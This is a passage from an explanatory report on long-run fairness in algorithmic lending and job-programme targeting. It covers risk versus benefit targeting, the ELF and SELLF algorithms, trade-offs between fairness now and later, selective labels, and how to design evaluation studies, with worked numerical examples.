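The simulated offices ranked people by risk and used estimated benefit only to choose each person's programme. An office could also use benefit to decide who gets a place at all. Suppose it has one place and two candidates. The programme would cut one person's risk of long-term unemployment from 80% to 78%, and the other's from 50% to 35%. Ranking by risk gives the place to the first person. Over a hundred such pairs, ranking by risk prevents 2 cases of long-term unemployment, while ranking by benefit prevents 15.

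Let $Y(0)$ be a person's outcome without the programme and $Y(1)$ their outcome with it, where 1 means long-term unemployment. The two approaches rank people by different quantities:

$$\text{risk: } E[Y(0)\mid X]\qquad\qquad \text{benefit: } E[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid X]$$

In practice, many risk scores measure neither. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) explains that developers often train a score on everyone in the old data, including people who received help. If a course used to prevent bad outcomes for people with a certain record, the score will rate such people as low risk. An office that trusts the score will then stop sending them on the course.

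There are also good reasons to put need first. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that helping the most vulnerable fits common ideas of what people deserve, and that institutions often follow such priorities without stating them. Someone who prioritizes the worst-off could choose the person at 80%, but only if they count a gain to that person as at least 7.5 times as important as the same gain to the other.

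Risk is also much easier to estimate than benefit, because an office can learn it from records of people who received no help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares targeting by risk with targeting by expected benefit, using data from five randomised trials of grants to very poor Indian families, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, but benefits varied widely among people at the same risk.

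When Sharma and Wilder predicted benefit from the information a real office would have, ranking people by predicted benefit clearly did better than ranking them by risk only in the trial of class sizes. They then let the model see part of the outcome in advance, to imitate very accurate predictions. Ranking by benefit now did better in all five trials, and usually still did after they deliberately biased the data. A policymaker typically had to give someone at fairly high risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at fairly low risk to prefer ranking by risk in these cases. No office can see outcomes in advance, so this result shows what better data might achieve. An office with a few hundred past participants may do just as well by ranking by risk.

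### Forecasts with a guarantee

A forecast like the Swiss one gives a best estimate, but a bank may also want to know how likely that estimate is to be wrong. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, by Weber, Metevier and colleagues, presents an algorithm, ELF, that limits this risk. ELF searches for an accurate model under which the average later outcome $I$ in a chosen group is at least $\tau$, which could be the average under the bank's old model.

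ELF estimates what a new model $\pi$ would have achieved by reweighting the results of the old model $\beta$. If $\beta(x,\hat y)$ is the probability that the old model makes decision $\hat y$ for someone with record $x$, that person's outcome counts as

$$\hat I=\frac{\pi(x,\hat y)}{\beta(x,\hat y)}\,I$$

Suppose the old model approved 20 of 100 applicants with the same record, and the new one would approve 60. Two years later, the approved applicants have saved an average of £1,000 and the refused ones £400, for an overall average of £520. ELF gives each approved applicant a weight of 3 (0.6/0.2) and each refused applicant a weight of 0.5 (0.4/0.8). The forecast average under the new model is therefore $(20\times3\times1{,}000+80\times0.5\times400)/100=£760$.

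ELF uses one part of the bank's data to find a promising model and the rest to test it. If the test can't show with enough confidence that the group's average will reach $\tau$, ELF returns "No Solution Found". The bank sets the permitted risk, say 10%, and Weber and colleagues prove that ELF returns a model that breaks the requirement in at most that share of cases. The share is of all cases, including those where ELF returns no model, so if it returned one in only a fifth of cases, half of those models could break the requirement.

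The proof assumes that the effect of a decision depends on the decision and not on which model made it. It also assumes that the old model sometimes made every decision that the new one might make. Weber and colleagues say that many standard classifiers easily satisfy this second assumption because they give every label some probability. But this holds only if the bank draws its decisions at random with those probabilities. A bank that approves everyone above a cut-off and refuses everyone else has no loan outcomes for people below the cut-off, even if its classifier outputs probabilities. If it approved such people only 1% of the time, the estimate for a new model that approved 60% of them would count each of those few borrowers 60 times.

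ELF has an advantage over the Swiss method when a bank has made random decisions with recorded probabilities and nobody has overruled them. The bank knows exactly how it reached each decision, so it doesn't have to assume that its records capture a caseworker's hidden reasons.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care. The model predicted who would have a full-time job after leaving care. Its predictions had to leave both Black and White youth at least as well off as the old model's did, with a 10% risk of failure allowed for each group. In 500 trials for each amount of data, ELF never returned a model that broke this requirement. Methods that enforce static metrics always failed for Black youth and often or always failed for White youth. ELF found a solution 91% of the time with 4,096 records. With 1,000 records, its solutions were 83% accurate,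 compared with over 90% for the other methods.

However, the later outcomes in this experiment were invented. In the main version, the outcome was 0.9 for a favourable prediction and 0 for an unfavourable one, plus random variation that the model could not affect. Meeting the requirement therefore meant making favourable predictions at least as often as the old model in each group. The other methods had no information about this requirement, so their failure is unsurprising. The experiment confirms that ELF's calculations work when its assumptions hold, but it does not show that a bank could forecast real savings this way.

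### What the forecasts leave out

Forecasting long-run effects requires old data, which may not reflect current conditions. To learn how loans affect savings after ten years, a bank needs data on loans made at least ten years ago, and Weber and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if conditions have changed since then. Liu, Raji and colleagues report a concern about "zombie predictions" in American courts, where risk scores trained before recent reforms may overestimate how many defendants will be rearrested. Even a recent forecast can go out of date while the algorithm stays the same. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines property assessments, which stay fixed for a year or more while the market moves, and finds that their fairness can improve or worsen after deployment.

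Spillovers are harder to detect because they do not appear in an individual's record. Suppose a course gets 11 extra people in every 100 into work, but 5 of them take jobs that unemployed non-participants would have found. The net gain is only 6, yet a comparison of participants with non-participants shows more than 11, because the lost jobs lower employment among non-participants. If most of the people who lose out are women, the course could widen the gender gap even when the comparison suggests that it narrows it.

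A related problem is that the Swiss simulation limits the number of places in each programme but ranks everyone at once, whereas real jobseekers register throughout the year. An office that fills its computer courses in January has no places left for someone at higher risk who registers in March. The most striking result, a gender gap of 0.9 points, also requires five times as many places. The forecast assumes that the new teachers are as good as the old ones and that employers want five times as many graduates.

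Finally, caseworkers may ignore the forecast. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a randomised trial that tested this in Switzerland in 2005. A computer system predicted how many months of stable employment each jobseeker could expect from each programme. Half of the regular caseworkers in the participating offices could see these predictions and were free to disregard them. They looked at the predictions for 37% of their clients. The programme they chose matched the system's top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers, the same share as among caseworkers who couldn't see the predictions.

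In Zezulka and Genin's formula, the new policy left $P_{\text{post}}(d\mid g,x)$ unchanged, so even perfect estimates of the programmes' effects would have given a wrong forecast. Zezulka and Genin treat random and best-possible assignment as the lower and upper limits of what caseworkers might achieve with risk scores. The trial suggests that the lower limit is no change in assignment.

The caseworkers may have had good reasons for not following the system. When researchers asked Swiss caseworkers about their main goal for clients with few qualifications, around 40% named improving the client's personal situation and only 25% named a rapid return to work, the aim that Swiss law emphasises. Forcing caseworkers to follow the system might have produced the forecast assignments, but Behncke and colleagues warn that it could also reduce their motivation and waste their knowledge of their clients.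 Before paying for the software, an office can calculate its forecast for several levels of compliance, including none.

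## Choosing a policy when fairness now and fairness later conflict

Forecasts can show that the policy with the smaller gap this year will have the larger gap later. The imaginary bank faced this conflict between its closing policy, which offers small first loans, and its widening policy, which relaxes the threshold at once. With 100 eastern applicants a year, the closing policy produces 11 fewer approvals than the widening policy in the first three years and 15 more in the next three. Before deciding whether that exchange is acceptable, the bank should check whether it is necessary, since some apparent conflicts arise only because researchers count a single round of decisions.

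Researchers sometimes leave out later effects on purpose. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticises a paper on bail by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, which assumes that policymakers prefer the rule with the greatest immediate benefit among those that meet a fairness criterion. The assumption simplifies the mathematics but leaves out the possibility that detaining someone makes a later arrest more likely.

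### Whether fairness costs the lender anything

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo study a lender that gives fairness a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It picks the policy $\theta$ that minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta)+\lambda\,F(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the lender's loss and $F$ is unfairness. On the old data, the lender can reduce unfairness only by accepting a larger loss. But each policy then changes applicants' scores, as in the lending model of Liu and colleagues, and the lender applies the same policy to the changed population. A policy with a higher weight may now do at least as well on both measures and better on one. If so, the original policy was a poor choice for both sides.

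This happens when the fairer policy improves applicants by more than it cost the lender on the old data. The result depends on the applicant with whom the bank just breaks even. In the worked lending example, a default costs 4, a repaid loan earns 1, and this applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying. Suppose that repaying raises the chance to 0.9. The bank can then expect to earn 0.5 on the next loan, and after a default it simply stops lending. The first loan is therefore worth $0.8\times0.5=0.4$ to the bank in the next round, while a refusal is worth nothing. The general formula for this gain is

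$$c\,(\alpha^+-\bar c)$$

where $c$ is the cost of a default, $\bar c$ is the break-even chance and $\alpha^+$ is the applicant's chance after repaying. The gain is positive whenever repaying makes people more reliable, so a lender that ignores fairness does worse in the next round than one that gives it a little weight.

However, the comparison leaves out the lender's first-round loss. Lending to an applicant with a 0.75 chance of repaying costs the bank 0.25 in the first round. If repaying raises that chance to 0.85, the bank can expect to earn back only about 0.19 in the second, so it loses money over the two rounds even though the second is profitable. The first loan costs almost nothing when the applicant is close to the break-even point, so the result is reliable for small changes in policy but doubtful for large ones.

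The outcome also depends on what counts as unfair. Under the Rawlsian version of the measure, the lender tries only to reduce refusals in the group that has more of them, and never raises the threshold for either group. (This is a rule about the worst-off group, not Rawls's fair equality of opportunity.) Under the egalitarian version, the lender tries to close the gap in refusals, which it can do partly by refusing more people in the better-off group. Both sides then benefit only if the lender gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses on the other, and the disadvantaged group doesn't overtake the other.

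The difference was large in simulations with American credit scores, where a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. The Rawlsian lender kept its threshold for white applicants near 600, while the egalitarian lender raised it to 700 at a weight of about 0.4. White people made up 88% of applicants, so the egalitarian lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and its loss was lowest when it ignored fairness. For the Rawlsian lender, every weight below a minimum was a poor choice for both sides.

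| Points gained by repaying | Minimum sensible weight | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight (655 without fairness) |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

These simulations measured unfairness by the refusal rate, so a policy could count as better for applicants even if many of the new borrowers defaulted. With a gain of 75 for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting, a borrower needs more than a two-thirds chance of repaying to benefit on average. A lender that lowers its threshold from 655 to 580 should check that applicants scoring 580 are that likely to repay.

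Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender that judges itself by accuracy can benefit when its borrowers become less likely to repay. Such a lender counts every refusal of someone who would have repaid as a mistake. Suppose an applicant has a 0.5 chance of repaying. If the lender refuses, the chance stays at 0.5, and refusing again next time adds 0.5 expected mistakes. If it lends and the applicant defaults, the chance falls to, say, 0.2, and the next refusal adds only 0.2. In a simulation where scores could only fall, accuracy improved as Black applicants became less likely to repay. A lender that measured profit instead saw no improvement.

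Fairness can still reduce profit over the long run. Rateike and colleagues added up profit and unfairness over 200 simulated rounds. The policy designed only to maximize immediate profit earned the most under every set of assumptions, but it was also very unfair. Policies that enforced equal opportunity in each round lost money overall. The policy designed for a fair equilibrium made a smaller profit with very little unfairness.

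### Investing over many rounds

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, measure the conflict by the share of the best possible profit that a lender gives up to meet a fairness limit:

$$\text{price of fairness}=1-\frac{\text{best profit within the limit}}{\text{best profit without it}}$$

They take the worst case over all possible populations. Under their limit, the two groups' average scores can differ by at most a set amount after the loans are made.

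In one round, the price can be close to 1, meaning the bank gives up almost all its profit. Suppose two groups start with almost the same average score, and the gap between their averages may not exceed 1 point. Everyone in group A would repay, so each loan to A earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 10. Loans to group B earn nothing and can raise its average by at most half a point. The bank can then raise A's average by only 1.5 points, so it lends to 15% of A and gives up 85% of its profit. Thomsen's objection applies again, because the bank meets the limit by refusing people who would have benefited. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can be close to 1 even when the groups' scores are distributed almost identically, if the limit is tighter than in this example.

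The cost to the bank can nearly disappear over many rounds. Jabbari and Wang sort applicants by whether a loan is profitable and whether it can be expected to raise their score. *Investment candidates* are applicants whose loans lose the bank money but should raise their score, like the borrowers with a 0.7 chance in the worked example. If one of them costs the bank 0.5 a round for four rounds and then earns it 0.5 a round, the bank breaks even after eight rounds and is 6 ahead after 20. A bank that reviews its policy every two years would see only a loss. Scores have a maximum, so if the bank keeps lending to everyone whose score should rise, both groups' borrowers eventually reach it, and the early losses become a negligible part of total profit.

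The proof needs very strong assumptions. In the main version, the bank lends only to people who have never defaulted, and their chance of default must be tiny from the start. If scores run from 0 to 100 and group A has a 10-point lead, that chance can be at most 1%, even on a generous reading of the condition. A loan with a 1% risk of default loses money only if a default costs at least 99 times what a repaid loan earns, so few real lenders would have any investment candidates left. A second version allows more defaults, but the bank must observe many loans to each person before updating their score.

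The theorem also leaves out people whom a loan would probably harm. The policy never lends to them, and the fairness limit has to be loose enough to allow for their low scores. In the worked example, they make up half of group A and a tenth of group B. The bank would need to offer them something other than loans, such as advice or help with existing debts.

Public programmes face a similar choice between helping the people who will gain most now and helping the worst-off. In *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025) assume that people's welfare falls whenever they go without help, that it falls more for poorer people, and that better-off people gain more from help. Suppose an office can help 30 of 100 families each month, and that 30 of the families are better off and 70 are poor. A poor family's welfare rises by 50 with help and falls by 20 without it,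 while a better-off family's rises by 65 with help and falls by 10 without it.

Helping 30 better-off families raises average welfare by 5.5 a month at first, compared with 4 for helping 30 poor families. But an office that always helps the poorest gradually makes every family better off. Families then lose less in the months without help, and the average rises by 12.5 a month. An office that favors the better-off stays at 5.5 because it keeps helping the same 30 families while the rest get poorer.

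If the office can help only 10 families a month, the order reverses. When it helps the poorest, everyone's position worsens and the average eventually falls by 13 a month, compared with 11.5 if it keeps helping the same 10 families. Wu and colleagues prove that putting the worst-off first does at least as well in the long run if the budget is large enough to keep everyone from ruin, and that the opposite holds if no policy could do so. A programme for the worst-off can therefore fail because it is too small, and a trial with a tenth of the money might give a misleading result.

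### Limits for today and a target for later

A lender may have to meet a fairness rule in every round, whatever its long-term plans. In *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Hu and Zhang give the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids lenders to let race, age or religion influence their decisions. They argue for combining short-term and long-term constraints, because a long-term target alone allows biased decisions along the way and short-term rules alone do nothing about past discrimination.

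Hu, Lear and Zhang describe a way to do this in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm learns a lending policy by trial and error in a simulation. For short-term fairness, it compares the groups' approval rates among those of the latest 300 applicants who would repay. It reverses a decision if doing so would narrow the gap between groups and the policy was nearly undecided. For example, it might refuse an applicant whom the policy would have approved with a probability of 52%. Reversing only close decisions limits the bank's losses.

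For long-term fairness, the algorithm measures how many points, on average, people's scores would have to move for the two groups' distributions to match. If half of one group scores 600 and everyone else in both groups scores 700, the distance is 50 points. The algorithm then adjusts the reward from which the policy learns:

| | Groups' scores move closer | Groups' scores move apart |
|---|---|---|
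| Short-term gap within its limit | Bonus | No change |
| Short-term gap above its limit | No change | Penalty |

When fairness now and fairness later conflict, neither changes the reward, so the choice of policy depends on profit. This makes learning more stable, but it is an odd way to settle a moral question. A bank that cares more about one kind of fairness would have to change the reward for the two cases where they conflict.

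In the lending simulation, the combined method kept the short-term gap below 10 percentage points, and the distance between the groups' scores kept shrinking. An older method that added short-term fairness to a long-run objective also kept the short-term gap small, but the groups' scores moved apart. Profits were similar. In a simulated epidemic, however, the policy that prevented the most infections was the least fair, so the method doesn't always avoid a trade-off between fairness and other goals.

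The method could also break the kind of law that motivates it, because reversing a decision to balance two groups means taking the applicant's group into account. Where the law forbids that, a lender would need a short-term rule that doesn't use group membership, such as a minimum standard for everyone.

### The argument for accepting a gap now

Suppose the bank has looked for a policy that avoids the conflict and hasn't found one. The argument for choosing the closing policy then has four premises:

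1. The policy is likely to bring greater equality later.
2. The later gain is large enough to justify the losses before it.
3. The gain goes to people who have a claim to it.
4. The bank may ask the people who lose out to bear that loss.

The early losses are nearly certain, while the later gains depend on a model. If the model is wrong and the later gaps are the same under both policies, 11 people will have gone without loans with no later gain to offset the loss. Over six years, the exchange is worthwhile only if the forecast has at least about a 73% chance (11 in 15) of being right. If the gaps stay at 0 and 8 percentage points for four more years, the later gain rises to 47 loans, and a chance of about 23% is enough. A bank could therefore justify almost any early loss by extending the forecast far enough, even though the most distant years are the least certain.

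One objection is that the widening policy also needs a forecast of how its extra borrowers will fare. This is valid, though the forecast has to reach only a year or two ahead. The bank can further address the objection by committing in stages. If it stops after a year because the first loans haven't improved anyone's credit record, about 6 people will have lost out rather than 11.

If the bank only counts loans, it treats every refusal as equally harmful. A refusal this year might close a shop that already employs people, while one in year six might only delay a plan. The bank should therefore compare how much people lose as well as how many are refused. Discounting later loans just because they are later is no substitute for this comparison, for the reasons given in the discussion of choosing a metric.

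Eastern applicants in year six will have as good a claim to fair treatment as today's, but most of them will be different people. Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. Someone may reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later in their own life, but a gain to someone else doesn't make up for their loss, so the 15 loans don't compensate the 11 people who went without.

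This is a strong objection to simply subtracting 11 from 15, but it isn't a reason to choose the widening policy, which benefits today's applicants but harms later ones. The bank could instead compare individual complaints and choose the policy whose most serious complaint is least serious. It could also invite rejected applicants to reapply and offer them loans before anyone else, so that the people who gain later include some who lost out earlier.

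The people who go without loans under the closing policy live in the districts where the bank used to refuse everyone, so the bank would be asking the victims of its old policy to bear the burden of repair. Hellman distinguishes three duties that past injustice may place on people today: to help build a more just future, to compensate the victims, and to limit how they themselves treat those victims. The first two could support the closing policy, but the third counts against it because the bank would be refusing people for records that its own conduct damaged.

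The same problem arises for a lender that did nothing wrong, as in Hellman's case of Darnell, whose finances suffered from employers' discrimination. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman argued for a general duty not to compound injustice, but in later work on big data described a reason against doing so that other reasons can outweigh. On the later view, a large and likely gain for other victims of the same injustice could justify refusing Darnell a loan, though he would still have a complaint.

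The bank may be able to absorb the loss instead of the applicants. In the worked lending example, the policy with the greatest gain for the disadvantaged group lowered the bank's profit from 345 to 300 and left the other applicants no worse off. When the bank can afford such a policy, it has no good reason to make either group of applicants worse off. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest in this case. It would be stronger for a public lender with a fixed budget, where every loan to one person means one fewer for someone else.

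### Refusing loans for people's own good

Another defence of the closing policy is that some of the people it refuses are better off without a loan. The widening policy's gaps grow because some of its borrowers default. Liu and colleagues' model supports this defence, since a borrower with a 0.5 chance of repaying loses 37.5 points on average.

Often the bank doesn't need this defence, since it would lose money on that borrower and can refuse for that reason. The question becomes pressing when the loan is profitable, as with the earlier bank that can recover most of its loss by seizing property. That bank earns 0.1 on average from the same borrower, whose score still falls. Jabbari and Wang call such people *extractive candidates*. They exclude them by assuming that a loan always needs a higher chance of repayment to benefit the bank than to benefit the borrower.

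The case against refusing is that adults should be free to take risks with their own lives. Half of these borrowers would repay and gain 75 points, and an applicant may know things about her business that the bank doesn't. A credit score also leaves out much of what she might want the money for, such as a one-in-two chance of keeping her shop open, which she may value far more than her credit record. If the bank refuses, she may borrow from someone who charges more.

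The bank can answer that it isn't stopping her from borrowing, only declining to profit from a loan it expects to harm her. That answer is convincing when there are other lenders, but less so when the bank is the only one in the district. The bank can also point out that if she defaults, her family may lose their home or her employees their jobs, and that protecting them isn't paternalism.

Hellman's principle has a limited role here. If the loan would have made the applicant worse off, refusing it doesn't compound an earlier injustice, even if that injustice explains her low chance of repaying. But this holds only if the bank is right about the harm, and the bank has an interest in believing that it is, because protecting the applicant sounds like a better reason for refusal than avoiding a loss.

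The imaginary bank has promised not to make loans it expects to leave borrowers poorer. It could keep that promise without deciding everything for its applicants. It could tell them how often people with similar records default and what usually follows, offer a smaller loan that would do little damage if they defaulted, and let them present evidence that the forecast doesn't fit their case. It should be most willing to accept their judgement when the likely loss is small and falls only on them.

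### A procedure for choosing

Suppose the bank has forecasts for five policies. All figures are for 100 eastern applicants a year, and costs are in the same units of profit as in the worked lending example.

| Policy | Standard loans, year 1 | Defaults, year 1 | Creditworthy, year 10 | Yearly cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 40 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Lower threshold | 60 | 14 | 36 | 30 |
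| First loans, using existing staff | 30 | 5 | 49 | 10 |
| First loans, using new staff | 40 | 6 | 49 | 20 |
| First loans, through a broker | 40 | 6 | 46 | 25 |

**Minimum protections.** The bank decides that standard loans to sound eastern applicants must not fall below today's 40 and defaults must not exceed 10. These limits exclude the lower threshold and the version with existing staff, who would have less time for standard loans. Both limits protect people in the early years, whom a target for year ten would not protect. Any legal limits belong here too, because otherwise an illegal policy could eliminate a legal one in the next comparison.

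**The bank can discard any policy that is no better than another on any count and worse on at least one.** This rules out the broker, because new staff would achieve more for less money with the same number of defaults. The bank must compare policies using its forecasts, because Valdrighi and colleagues show that a policy that looks efficient on old data can turn out worse for both sides, and the reverse can also happen. Their study compares only policies that were efficient on the old data, so it could miss a better one that the lender had already discarded.

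The bank can then test the two remaining options, the present rules and first loans with new staff, against wrong assumptions. The forecast of 49 assumes that a first loan raises the yearly chance of becoming creditworthy to 0.2. If the loan raises the chance only to 0.12, the forecast is 44. If people take on debts they can't manage and the chance falls to 0.03, it is 37. In that last case, the present rules do better on defaults, creditworthiness and cost, and equally well on standard loans. The bank has to judge how likely that case is. It can't do so from the table alone, so it most needs to learn how first loans affect people's chance of becoming creditworthy.

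**The bank should record who loses from its choice.** If the bank chooses the first loans, it pays 20 a year, and two more people in every 100 applicants default. It also turns away 20 people who would have received a loan under the lower threshold, of whom 10 would have repaid. A report on gaps or profits would not show these people. In one of Palit and colleagues' simulations, a lender met its target for equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants while between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. The bank should write down how many such people it expects, in which years, and what it will offer them instead. Before choosing, it should show these figures to the residents who review its goal.

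## Measuring long-run effects after deployment

Suppose the imaginary bank introduces its first loans and, ten years later, 49 of every 100 eastern applicants are creditworthy, as it forecast. The loans may not be the reason. Wages may have risen, or poorer families may have moved away. To measure the loans' effect, the bank has to estimate how many applicants would have been creditworthy without them.

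Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, argue that institutions should evaluate automated systems as policy changes, not only by how well they predict. Institutions should therefore record scores, decisions and outcomes. If outcomes don't improve, the records can show whether staff ignored the scores, as the Swiss caseworkers did, or acted on them to no effect.

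### Finding a comparison

The simplest method compares outcomes before and after the policy, but it mixes the policy's effect with changes in the economy. Suppose the creditworthy share rises from 40% to 46% in the eastern districts, and from 40% to 44% in a similar city without first loans. The difference between the two rises, 2 percentage points, is a better estimate of the policy's effect than 6, but it is right only if both areas would have changed by the same amount without the policy. The bank can check whether they moved together in earlier years, but something could still affect only one of them later, such as a factory closing.

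| Design | Who is compared | What it assumes | Limit for long-run effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People who win and lose a lottery for the policy | Neither group affects the other | Lasts only while the losers go without |
| Staggered introduction | Branches that have the policy and branches still waiting | Branches would otherwise have changed in parallel, which a random order makes likely | Ends when the last branch joins |
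| Comparison around a threshold | People just above and just below a cut-off | Nothing else changes at the cut-off, and nobody manipulates scores to cross it | Reveals little about people far from the cut-off |
| Early outcomes | Either side of any comparison above, after a year or two | The early outcome captures the policy's whole later effect | Fails if the policy changes what the early outcome means |

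A lottery is the most reliable of these, but it means withholding the policy from some people. That is easy to defend if 400 people want a first loan and the bank can afford only 200, because it would have to turn half of them away anyway. If the bank could lend to all 400, a lottery is justified only if nobody yet knows whether the loans help. Introducing an untested policy everywhere is also an experiment on people, and the bank would learn less from it. The bank should decide in advance how many defaults would end the trial.

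Staggered introduction seems kinder because every branch eventually joins. But if the last branch joins after three years, the bank can only compare ten years under the policy with seven, never with ten years without it.

### Outcomes the bank never sees

Even with a good comparison group, the bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which a decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people it selects.

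Suppose the bank accepts 30% of a group and 80% of those borrowers repay. Then at least 24% of the group are qualified. None or all of the refused 70% might be qualified too, so the qualified share of the group is between 24% and 94%. The true positive rate, which is the share of qualified people who get a loan, is between 26% (24 out of 94) and 100%. If the bank assumes that refused applicants are no more likely to repay than its borrowers, the ranges shrink only to 24–80% and 30–100%.

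Measuring fairness only among borrowers hides unfairness between groups. Every borrower was approved, so the true positive rate among them is 100% in every group and the equal-opportunity gap is always zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves this, and also shows that two other metrics can be equal among accepted people but differ between the full groups.

A bank can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but the errors then distort the gap. Let $r$ be a group's refusal rate and $\epsilon$ the amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among the people refused. For the gap in qualification between two groups,

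$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+(r_1\epsilon_1-r_2\epsilon_2)$$

Suppose the bank refuses 40% of applicants from elsewhere (group 1) and 70% from the east (group 2), and its predictions for refused applicants are 10 points too high in both groups. The estimated average is then 4 points too high for group 1 and 7 points too high for group 2, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 7.

The paper's algorithm, SELLF, allows for such errors by holding the measured gap to half the permitted limit. It also encourages the lender to accept a wider range of applicants, so that the lender can learn more from its borrowers about the people it refuses. In a lending simulation with a limit of 5 points, SELLF left a true equal-opportunity gap of 3 points, while three earlier fairness algorithms that measured only accepted applicants left gaps of 30 to 41 points. But the lender earned less with SELLF.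 It started with 1,000 units of money and ended with about 1,250, compared with about 1,630 under the other algorithms. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm met the limit.

SELLF's guarantee, like that of the forecasting algorithm ELF, doesn't cover a bank with a fixed cut-off, because people below the cut-off have no chance of a loan. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study this case when applicants also change in response to the model. They prove that retraining only on accepted people can produce a model as far as possible from the one complete data would produce, even if nobody changes. In their example, everyone would repay, but the lender accepts only the tenth of applicants who have a certain feature. All of its borrowers repay, so the lender becomes more confident that the feature predicts repayment and never learns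 that the other nine tenths would repay too.

They propose planning for the worst plausible outcomes among refused people. Suppose the chance of repaying can't change by more than 1 percentage point for every 5 points of credit score. If borrowers at 650 repay 80% of the time, people at 600 must repay between 70% and 90% of the time. The lender then retrains on the least favourable values in that range. In a simulation based on real credit scores, this came closer to the result with complete data than the alternatives did. A doubly robust estimator, the kind of method used in the Swiss forecasts, failed, probably because a fixed cut-off violates its assumptions.

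But the lender needs to know how fast repayment can change with the score, and it can't learn this from borrowers above a cut-off, so accepting some applicants at random seems hard to avoid. Valdrighi and colleagues assume a value for this rate in their main experiments, and in another experiment they estimate it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants.

In a group of 1,000, for instance, the bank could lend to a random 70 of the 700 people it would normally refuse. If 35 repay, about half of the refused people are qualified, give or take 12 percentage points. The qualified share of the whole group is then between about 51% and 67%, and the bank's usual rule approves between 36% and 47% of qualified people. The test would also lead to 35 defaults. A bank that has promised not to make loans that it expects will leave borrowers poorer might lend only to people just below its cut-off,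 or lend them small amounts, but it would then learn less about everyone else.

A randomised comparison of two policies avoids part of the problem. Suppose the bank assigns applicants at random to its present rule or a new one. Per 100 applicants, the present rule makes 30 loans, of which 24 are repaid, and the new rule makes 40, of which 30 are repaid. Let $Q$ be the unknown number of applicants who would repay, which randomisation makes the same on both sides, apart from chance. If we count defaults and wrongful refusals as equally bad, the numbers of mistakes are

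$$\text{present: } 6+(Q-24)\qquad\qquad \text{new: } 10+(Q-30)$$

The new rule makes two fewer mistakes whatever $Q$ is. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use this reasoning to study judges. The change in the true positive rate, however, does depend on $Q$. The rate rises by $6/Q$, which could be anything from about 7 to 20 percentage points, so the bank still can't say how much the gap with another group has changed.

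### How many people a study needs

Suppose about 40% of people have the outcome of interest, and a trial gives half of them the new policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the trial needs about

$$N=\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p\,(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

people in total. With $p=0.4$ and an average effect of 2 percentage points ($\delta=0.02$), that is about 19,000. Detecting a 2-point change in the gap between two equally large groups takes four times as many, about 75,000. The effect in each group depends on only half the people, and the change in the gap combines the uncertainty of two such estimates. If one group is a tenth of the total, the number rises to about 209,000.

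Many institutions cannot reach these numbers. If the imaginary bank has 100 eastern applicants and 100 others each year, a ten-year trial would include 2,000 people and could reliably detect only a change of about 12 points or more in the gap. The bank wants to cut the gap from 20 points to 10. Even if it succeeded, the trial would have only about a 63% chance of detecting the change.

Assigning whole branches instead of individuals raises the required sample size further, because people at the same branch tend to have similar outcomes. The required size grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people per branch and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 50 people per branch and $\rho=0.02$, a study needs almost twice as many people. Several banks could pool their results to reach that number, provided they run nearly the same policy.

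### Losses, delays and spillovers

Long studies lose track of some participants. Suppose the bank traces 90% of the people it offered first loans and 80% of the comparison group, and half of those it finds in each group are creditworthy. The loans appear to have had no effect, but the true effect could be anything from −15 to +15 percentage points, because between 45% and 55% of the first group could be creditworthy, and between 40% and 60% of the second. The bank can use credit records to find many of the missing people and search intensively for a random sample of the rest to learn how they differ, though neither method finds people who have emigrated.

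Sometimes the policy determines who stays in the data. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) examines a randomized experiment in a court, which people re-enter only if police arrest them again. The judge's first decision may affect whether they are arrested again, so the experiment's groups may no longer be comparable among people with second arrests, even though first cases were assigned at random. Earlier analyses used only first arrests, which avoids this bias but leaves out the later effects. A bank has the same problem if it studies only people who apply again.

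Evaluators use early outcomes mainly because later ones are slow to appear. A *surrogate index* combines several early outcomes into a forecast of the late one, using older data that include both the early and late outcomes. As a simple example with one early outcome, suppose people who have paid on time for a year have a 60% chance of being creditworthy ten years later, and others have a 30% chance. If first loans raise the share who pay on time from 50% to 70%, the forecast share who are creditworthy ten years later rises by $0.2\times30=6$ percentage points.

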